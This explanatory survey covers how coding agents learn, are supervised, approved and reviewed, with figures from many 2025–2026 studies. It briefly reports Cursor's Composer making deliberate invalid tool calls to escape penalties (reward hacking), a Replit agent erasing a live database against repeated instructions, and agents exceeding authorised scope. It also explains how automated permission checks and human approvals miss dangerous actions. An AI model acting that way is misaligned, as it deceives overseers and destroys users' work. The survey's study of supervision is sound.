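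Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring an agent together with its descendants, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes sharing experience among the agents. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for choosing parents and keeping agents.

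Live-SWE-agent changes its harness during a task, mostly by creating tools for the problem. In Wong and colleagues' comparison of harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro, it solved 45.8% of the tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 2.2 points more than SWE-agent. Their own harness, Confucius, beat SWE-agent by 9.1 points. A second agent had refined Confucius's tools by repeatedly revising and testing the harness until the scores stopped rising. In this comparison, improving the harness in advance raised the score about four times as much as improving it during the task. Improving it in advance also lets people inspect the finished version before anyone uses it.

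### Retraining on what users do

Of the three methods, only changing the weights changes the model itself. The self-play training by Wei and colleagues does this, but before release and with bugs the model created. Retraining on deployed use bases its reward on what real users do, such as whether they keep or discard the model's code.

In September 2025, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, described a system that uses programmers' responses to train Tab, its model for suggesting their next edit. The reward was 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

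Cursor released a new version of Tab, collected users' reactions to it for training, and repeated the cycle. Releasing a version and gathering the data took one and a half to two hours. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is an improvement for users bothered by bad suggestions, but users can accept wrong code, and a model can raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion in difficult cases.

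In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, the model behind its agent, with new versions as often as every five hours. It also reported a case of reward hacking. The training had at first discarded any run with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those runs as failures.

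When an agent is trained on users' reactions, the reward arrives quickly, but some mistakes take months to appear. If an agent fixed a date parser for British customers and broke it for Canadians, the programmer might accept the change that afternoon, and training would reinforce it. Users also can't inspect what retraining changed. A team can delete a bad line from AGENTS.md, but if a new version of the model handles its code worse, the team can only wait, switch models or add an instruction to compensate.

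### Does an agent learn from a sequence of tasks?

An agent that learns from its work should do better on the fiftieth issue it handles in a repository than it would with its memory erased. A good experiment would keep the model and harness fixed, present the issues in the order they arose, and run the sequence once with memory and once without. The advantage from memory should grow as the agent accumulates notes.

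The existing experiments test parts of this.

| Experiment | Tasks | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucius notes, Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Wong and colleagues) | The same 151 repository tasks again | 53.0% | 54.4% |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Ouyang and colleagues) | A stream of issues from SWE-bench Verified | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Ouyang and colleagues) | A stream of tasks on one shop's administration site | 44.5% | 51.1% |
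| ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 (Zhang and colleagues) | A stream of tasks with the same simulated apps | 42.4% | 56.1% |

Wong and colleagues had an agent write notes on each task and then attempt the same task again with those notes. They call this cross-session learning, although the agent was only repeating tasks it had already attempted. It solved about two more tasks with the notes, but rerunning an agent without notes can change more results than that. The notes reduced the text the agent processed by about 11%. Maintainers seldom need the same bug fixed twice, so this saving is mainly useful when an interrupted run has to start again.

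The other three results are for new tasks, because the agent attempted each task before saving any lessons from it. On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank also shortened the average run from 30.3 steps to 27.5. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%. Chance could account for part of each gain, but two gains make it less likely that ReasoningBank has no benefit.

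The larger gains from memory come from settings where the tasks have more in common. Two issues in different projects may share nothing except general good practice, whereas a fact about how a simulated email app works can help with dozens of AppWorld tasks. The experiments used different models, so the pattern is only suggestive. Gains within a single repository should fall somewhere in between, since its issues share the same code and test commands but each has its own fault. Khatri's near misses suggest a smaller effect on success, because the agents mostly failed for lack of skill. Memory might do more to save time than to increase the number of issues solved.

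None of these experiments follows an agent through successive issues in one repository. ReasoningBank's test is the closest for code, but it uses SWE-bench Verified, which mixes several projects. ReasoningBank's two average scores also don't show whether the advantage grew over time. A constant advantage could come from a few general lessons the agent saved early, which a developer could have written into the instructions on the first day.

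Task order also matters, because memory can leak answers. If an agent works on a 2024 copy of the date-parser project and then gets an issue from 2022, it may already have read the fix and saved it in its notes. Internet access can leak answers too. Khatri blocked GitHub and deleted later changes from each project's history. Gloaguen and colleagues allowed web access, but checked the runs by hand and found no cheating.

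Model changes are probably the most common source of confusion about how much an agent's notes help. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Pro without any memory raised the score by 19.8 points, more than four times as much as ReasoningBank added to Flash. A team that has kept notes for a year and changed models twice will probably find its agent much better. To measure how much the notes contributed, the team could test the current model on the same few dozen new issues with and without the notes.

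## How agents are deployed and how much independence users give them

A coding agent on a programmer's own computer can usually access the same files she can, and it can often use her passwords and cloud accounts too. How independently it works depends on how much of that access she removes and when she requires it to ask for permission.

### An ordinary deployment

Suppose a maintainer wants an agent to fix the date parser overnight. She runs it on an isolated machine or in a container with a copy of the project and little else, so a mistaken deletion destroys only the copy. The agent works on its own branch. GitHub's agent, for example, can push to a dedicated branch but not directly to the main one (Salerno, Gao et al., *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). The agent's password works only for this repository, so it can't open the customer database as hers can. Network rules let it download packages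 from a few named sites and block everything else. The harness records every command, so she can see in the morning what happened. The agent stops and hands the work back to her when the tests pass, when it has used up its time or money, or when it needs something outside these limits.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) advises engineers to write down such limits before every run. The list includes the agent's goal, what it must leave alone, its tools and permissions, a measurable stopping condition, the evidence it should return, who steps in if it gets stuck, and a budget.

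Written limits still need enforcement. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* (2026) recounts how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a freeze on changes, although its user had told it eleven times to change nothing. The agent had reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. Giving it read-only access to the database would have prevented the loss. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, and both companies paused some of their training or testing.

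However, isolation takes work. Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Many developers skip it. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited through social media and a paid panel. About 53% restrict what their agents can access, and 63% require approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 20% log or audit what their agents do, and without a record, it is hard to trace an action that left no mark in the code.

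People often restrict an agent's environment so that they can give it more freedom there. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of 107 practitioners were more willing to grant a permission if the agent worked in an isolated environment. However, 62% would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator access.

### Four approval modes

Inside those limits, the user still has to choose how much to approve.

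| Mode | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether each command or edit goes ahead | She stops reading the requests |
| Approval of a plan | The approach, before the agent edits anything | The plan leaves out most individual commands |
| Automatic approval with a check | Only what the check sends back to her | The check misses some dangerous actions |
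| Unattended run | The task at the start and the result at the end | Nobody notices a mistake until the run is over |

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. When fixing a date parser, for example, it would ask before editing the file, running the tests and pushing the branch. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that this defeats the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

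Users approve a plan once, before the agent starts editing. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A maintainer might disagree with a plan to pass the customer's country to the parser, but she has little reason to object to a request to run the tests. Plans also reveal the problems that developers most often correct. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervene when an agent misunderstands the task, 54% when it chooses a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 34% when it is about to run a risky command. A plan doesn't list every command, so the user needs another mode for the work that follows.

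In an automated check, a second model reads each potentially harmful action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called Auto-review.

In an unattended run, nobody approves anything until the end. Users can also turn off the agent's permission requests while they are present, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. Other users give the agent nearly as much independence through broad standing rules. In June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any script in a language such as Python, which allows it to do almost anything.

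The same person may use several modes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once with the automated check, but approves each step himself when the work affects other teams. Habits also differ a lot between people. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, and found the most in testing and the least in planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained only 2%. The other 70% includes measurement error and cases where one developer trusts agents with testing and another with documentation, so the 2% may understate how much the task matters.

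### Why frequent requests lose value as a check

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But if one request in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a careful user will read for almost three hours to catch one dangerous command. Each harmless request also gives her more reason to expect that the next one will be harmless.

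Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous permission request from a coding agent. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

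Adding human testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused just 6 commands that the check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that the testers approved.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were working on an artificial project where a bad command would do them no harm. A programmer protecting her own customer database would probably read more carefully. The fall over time may also partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. Even so, these factors don't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

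Developers' self-reports are consistent with the experiment. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review is a poor predictor of whether developers review actions closely.

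Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible reason is that careless approval causes incidents, which those developers then know about.

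Some approval requests are almost impossible for users to judge, even with their full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports, gives the example of a request to run a project's set-up script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests like this were part of the problem in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the user had approved actions automatically.

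Asking users for approval less often may not make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, one relied on automated review, and one set rules in advance (allow, ask or never).

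The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with about 40% when people reviewed every action themselves. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. Automated review let through about 46% of the overreaching actions, no better than when people reviewed every action. That result tempers Anthropic's, although an 18-action day is too short for much fatigue to build up and the tasks weren't programming.

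Some platforms now let users do more than approve or reject an agent's action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for confirmation or hand control to a person, who changes the details or adds information before the action runs. It also cites Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

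### What the automated check catches and misses

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, Claude Code's automated check sorts actions in three steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them through the project's history.
3. A second model checks everything else, including most commands and web requests. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one blocked.

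The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the checker to approve a bad action, and malicious instructions in a web page don't reach the checker directly.

Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches from the shared server. The check blocks this because she may have meant only the copies on her own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the run ends.

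In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. A single block doesn't end the run, which matters because, if false blocks are independent, about 55% of runs with 200 such actions would have at least one. The check also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

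Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and its miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. These sessions came from real use, which makes them more relevant than a staged test, but users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

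Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant permission requests but wants more independent confirmation. He points out that a harmful software package can look like an ordinary part of running the tests, and he doubts that any version of the check could stop that. He would rather keep dangerous data and tools out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's advice is partly similar. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended isolated environments, and the company still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

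### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents. It measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had changed little over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it declined because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. By the same reasoning, holiday projects may also have contributed to the rise.

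Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. These sessions had no approval requests because the study came before the automated check became the default. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

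Automatic approval and interruptions can rise together because interrupting the agent partly replaces rejecting its requests. A new user who dislikes a command rejects the agent's request to run it, which doesn't count as an interruption. An experienced user who has turned off these requests has to interrupt the agent to stop the same command.

This switch to automatic approval could explain the whole increase only if people interrupt about twenty times as often once they turn off the requests. As a rough calculation, suppose users interrupt 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval. Then the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% for new users and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9% for experienced ones. A difference that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also watch more closely or attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic suggests.

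The comparison also involves different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked the tool may have left before they became experienced.

The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

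Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes wrongly classified them as involving a person.

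Independent data support some of these findings. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. In data up to September 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to the rate for Anthropic's new users, although these developers were early adopters. In another 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had stopped. Interruptions are therefore a small part of supervision, and a low interruption rate is weak evidence about whether a user is paying attention.

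Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, but Anthropic found that Claude Code does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic's count also included pauses to request a password or gather test results, which may explain part of the difference.

### What users decide and what their expertise adds

In Anthropic's June 2026 study, users made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. The agent took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions as well as the execution decisions, and about 8 when the user kept control of execution.

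A model also rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who knew which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to program. A typical instruction from a novice led to 5 actions and one from an expert to 12, a ratio of 2.4. Much of that gap comes from the work experts do. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions, reducing the ratio to about 1.4.

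Sessions by more expert users also succeeded more often. The strictest measure required a model to judge the session successful and to find hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for intermediate to expert users. Novices also gave up more easily. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for the other groups.

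A programming background made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations met the strict measure 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This suggests that users can delegate most of the programming if they understand the problem well enough to notice a wrong answer.

The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, however, so they aren't independent. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make the user look like a novice. The link between expertise and success is probably real, since it appears on several measures and after adjusting for the kind of work, but its size is uncertain.

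Both studies cover one company's models and rely on those models to classify much of the data. Their figures for Claude Code also leave out runs with no person in the conversation, where agents work most independently, so the figures probably understate how much autonomy people grant.

### Could agents handle more independence than they get?

Anthropic concluded from its February data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it called a "significant deployment overhang". It reasoned that older models must have had unused ability, because the longest turns had lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model. But the rise could also have been smooth because people adopt new models gradually, because harnesses improved, or because the mix of users changed.

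Anthropic's own staff provided more direct evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention can therefore go with better results. But the models were improving during those months, so the staff may have trusted them more as they became more reliable. In that case, the models' autonomy kept pace with their ability, and there was no unused ability to explain.

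The third comparison is with the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers measure different things. The five hours is a person's working time, and an agent that works ten times as fast would finish in 30 minutes. A turn can also be short because the request was small, such as a question about what the date parser does. A 50% chance of success is also a weak reason to leave an agent unsupervised on important work.

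The approval figures better support the more limited claim that people could probably remove many approval requests with little loss. If users approve 97% of requests, most requests only delay the work. Whether people should remove all of them depends on how much damage the rare bad action could do. A maintainer may sensibly let an agent run for hours on an isolated copy of the date-parser project, but require her approval for every command it runs on her customers' invoices.

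When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, many wanted more reliable agents, but more than half of the answers also mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. Some of the gap between what models can do and what people let them do may therefore come from missing safeguards, which a stronger model wouldn't provide.

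A company could measure how much of agents' ability goes unused by randomly assigning similar developers to approve each action, approve a plan or use an automated check. It could then compare how much of the agents' work the developers still accepted a month later and how much damage the agents did. If the agents with more independence did as well on both counts, that would be good evidence of unused ability. The August 2026 change of default was a chance to run such an experiment, but Anthropic's published comparisons of real sessions are between people who chose their own settings.

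## How agents' changes are reviewed, merged and answered for

An agent's change normally reaches the project as a pull request, however much freedom the agent had while working, and someone then decides whether to merge it. Open-source projects make these decisions in public, so researchers can count how often maintainers accept agents' work. The counts don't measure code quality alone, because maintainers' decisions also depend on the task, the project and the person behind the pull request.

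### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Most of this research draws on one dataset, AIDev, which Hao Li and two colleagues released in 2025. It contains pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers identified these pull requests by traces the tools leave, such as a bot account, a branch name that begins with the tool's name, or a line in the description that credits the tool. Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests in under two months, according to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually work with the part of AIDev that covers repositories starred (bookmarked) by at least 100 GitHub users. This part holds 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories, up to 1 August 2025.

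A search for traces of agents misses any agent whose user removes its traces. It also groups together agents used in very different ways. Nachuma and Zibran (2026) point out in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that AIDev doesn't separate agents that worked alone from agents that a person directed. Farrag (2026) reports in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent-written pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works in the repository. A person may therefore have chosen the task, read the code and judged it worth submitting, even when these studies count the pull request as an agent's.

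Agreement among several of these studies is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share a source and often count the same pull requests. Those pull requests date from a period when some of the agents were only months old.

### Claude Code compared with the same developers' other work

One study outside AIDev has an unusually good comparison group. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for pull requests whose descriptions contained "Generated with Claude Code", from the tool's release in February 2025 to 30 April, then sampled an equal number without that phrase by the same authors in the same projects. They collected 567 of each, from 157 projects.

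| | With Claude Code | Same developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Unrevised, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged unrevised, as a share of all submitted | 46% | 53% |

The same people submitted both groups of pull requests, so a maintainer's trust in the person can't explain much of the seven-point difference, but the kind of work might. Among the merged pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified by hand, 18.8% of Claude Code's involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the others, and 24.9% involved refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), compared with 14.9%. About 40% of Claude Code's pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the others, and a change that does several things gives a reviewer more to object to. The comparison group also includes pull requests from as far back as April 2024, and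 some of its authors may have used AI without saying so.

The 83.8% figure is limited evidence about pull requests from strangers, because every contributor in the study had also submitted ordinary pull requests to the same project. A maintainer who gets an agent's pull request from an unknown account doesn't have that history as a reason to expect good work.

Revised pull requests needed about the same amount of revision in both groups. Of the revised Claude Code pull requests, 47.7% had a bug fixed, 29.0% had documentation changes, and 23.4% had coding style changes. Since 45.1% of the merged pull requests needed revision, roughly one in five had a bug fixed between submission and merge.

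### Five agents compared by task

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports how often maintainers merged each agent's work on ten kinds of task, based on the smaller part of AIDev. The table shows four of the ten.

| | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
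| Features | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Bug fixes | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Tests | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Average of all task types | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Pull requests | 21,799 | 1,541 | 459 | 4,827 | 4,970 |

All five agents did better on documentation than on features. The averages give each task type equal weight, so Claude Code's three pull requests for performance improvements count as much as its 250 for features. If every pull request counts equally, Claude Code's average rate falls from 66% to about 59%.

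The merge rate for all agents combined depends just as much on which agents supplied the pull requests. Nachuma and Zibran found that maintainers had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging, and left 6.9% open. Codex accounts for almost two thirds of the pull requests, and the merge rate for the other four agents together is about 51%.

### Why raw acceptance rates mislead

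An agent's overall rate depends on which tasks people give it. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Documentation changes | Features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 submitted, 90% merged | 20 submitted, 50% merged | 82% |
| Agent B | 20 submitted, 92% merged | 80 submitted, 55% merged | 62% |

Agent B has a higher acceptance rate than Agent A on both kinds of work, but its overall rate is 20 points lower because most of its work is on features, which maintainers reject more often. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and a team that chose an agent by overall rate would pick the worse one. If each agent had submitted 50 changes of each kind, A's overall rate would have been 70% and B's 73.5%.

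In the real data, the mix of tasks does not explain the gap between Codex and Copilot. Codex is ahead in all ten categories. Copilot's overall rate is 43.0%, and it would still be about 43% if Copilot had Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own rate in each category.

Other differences in the mix of pull requests could explain much of the gap. Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request before it starts work, so its failed attempts are public. A developer who checks Codex's finished change before opening a pull request can discard a bad one without leaving a public record. The agents may also work in different sorts of project. The median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex's pull requests and 13 hours for Copilot's, and 98.2% of Codex's had no review comments. That would fit a developer merging her own agent's work in her own repository, where acceptance mostly confirms a decision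 she had already made. Copilot also had more pull requests still open when data collection ended, and these count as not merged.

Codex may have written better code as well, but these data can't show it. Commit messages, one of the few other signs of care in the data, point the opposite way. Rahman and colleagues used a trained classifier to identify messages that explain both what changed and why. It identified 32% of Codex's messages, the lowest share among the five agents, and 68% of Claude Code's.

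The fairest comparison would assign agents at random to the same set of issues in the same projects and hide the agents' names from reviewers. If that isn't possible, keeping the developer and project the same, as Watanabe and colleagues do, removes more distortion than sorting by task type.

### Why maintainers reject agents' work

A pull request can be closed because the code was wrong or because the maintainer had already fixed the problem herself. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the comments, test results and later commits of 717 pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. Two people independently classified each pull request and agreed closely.

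Of the 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, such as changes that broke the tests or that a reviewer said didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, including duplicates, changes that other work had replaced, and inactive pull requests. The remaining 33.1% had no recorded reason.

Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors. That is right for the workflow cases, but a third of the rejections are unexplained, so agents' errors could have caused anywhere from 36% to 69% of the total, depending on how many of the unexplained pull requests failed on quality. A maintainer who thinks a change is poor may close it without explanation, especially if she doesn't expect an agent to learn from one. Some of the workflow causes may also be the agent's fault, since a careful contributor would have checked for an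 existing fix before writing another.

The reasons for rejection varied by agent. Workflow causes accounted for 45% of Devin's rejections but only 17% of Codex's, while clear failures accounted for 24% of Devin's and 48% of Codex's. So two agents with the same rejection rate could produce quite different proportions of broken code.

Code can also be unacceptable for reasons other than being broken. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests, half of them merged, and chose a main reason for each outcome. Among the 30 that maintainers hadn't merged, disagreement about the design was the most common reason, with 10 cases. Seven changes were incomplete, and only two were incorrect or failed the automated tests. The sample is small and partly hand-picked, so the proportions are rough. But a benchmark scored by tests would miss design disagreements.

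### What reviewers add before a merge

Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged pull requests. In 15.4%, a reviewer had visibly helped with the change. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits. The help usually concerned missing tests, the set-up of the automated checks or the project's conventions, and less often the main function of the code.

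Reviewers gave nearly all of their help to Copilot and Devin. They helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and 25 of Devin's 107, but only one of Codex's 167. The difference may again reflect where people do the work. The review doesn't show corrections that a developer makes to Codex's code before opening the pull request, so 15.4% is a minimum for how often people improved the agents' changes.

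In a statistical model of all the resolved pull requests, Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the strongest predictor of a merge. The model compares pull requests by the same agent, so this finding is consistent with Codex having the fewest review comments and the highest merge rate. The most likely explanation for the link is that reviewers spend time on changes that already look promising. GitHub also counts an approval as a review, so part of the link may come from maintainers approving a change just before they merge it.

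Larger changes and changes where someone force-pushed during the review were less likely to be merged. Force-pushing replaces the branch's history, so the reviewer can't easily see what is new. Adding tests or making more revisions had no clear effect of its own.

Reviewers also point out parts of the project that a contributor seems to have overlooked. A reviewer of the date-parser fix might write, "We already have a function for reading the customer's region." To measure how often this happens, Farrag used a program to check whether comments named something that already existed outside the change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% did. The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many such references.

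These comments were more common in larger repositories. The odds rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, so a rate of 5% in a project with 100 files would become about 6.6% in a project with 1,000. Agents' pull requests received such reminders slightly more often than people's, but Farrag counted the difference as negligible, even though agents start each task knowing nothing about the project. The comparison is between pull requests rather than between agents and people working alone, and the developer behind an agent may have told it where to look.

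### What acceptance leaves out

Maintainers decide whether to merge before anyone has used the code, and none of the studies of acceptance described here follow the code after that decision. If a bug causes wrong dates only in invoices from suppliers abroad, it could take months for anyone to notice, and until then the pull request counts as a success.

It is hard to measure what happens to agents' changes after they are merged. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using how often maintainers revert them as a main outcome, because people also undo changes when they redesign something. Code survival, the share of lines still in place after some months, is also unreliable, because teams remove good code when they replace a feature and leave bad code in place when nobody runs it or they are afraid to change it. Counting later bug fixes comes closest to measuring defects, provided researchers can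 trace each bug to the change that introduced it. They would also need to compare agents' code with people's code of the same age, in the same projects and for the same tasks, since new features attract more bug reports than documentation does.

Until such studies are common, the revisions found by Watanabe and colleagues give a rough idea of the risk. If a fifth of merged changes had a bug that someone caught before the merge, a project that merges similar changes unread will probably release some of those bugs. The number released depends on how many its tests catch.

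### Reviews written by other agents

More pull requests mean more reading for maintainers. Nicholas Tindle, who maintains the agent project AutoGPT, had around 150 open pull requests when GitHub interviewed him in May, and agents had written a large share of them, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* An obvious response is to let AI do some of the reviewing.

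Chowdhury and colleagues compared 281 AIDev pull requests that had comments only from automated reviewers against 1,176 that had comments only from people. They excluded pull requests with a formal approval or a request for changes.

| Who commented | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

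When both people and automated reviewers had commented, 61% to 68% of changes were merged, depending on which group was in the majority. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers can't effectively replace people. This comparison is poor evidence for that, though they may be right.

An automated reviewer may comment on every pull request in a project while the maintainer comments only on those that interest her. If she ignores a change that nobody needs and later closes it, it counts as an unmerged change with only an automated review, even though that review didn't influence her decision. Projects whose maintainers have lost interest would produce the same pattern. The open pull requests fit this explanation, since about twice as many were still waiting when only automated reviewers had commented. A project could settle whether human review affects the outcome by randomly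 choosing which pull requests a person must review, then comparing both merges and later defects. Merges alone wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer who correctly stops bad code lowers the merge rate.

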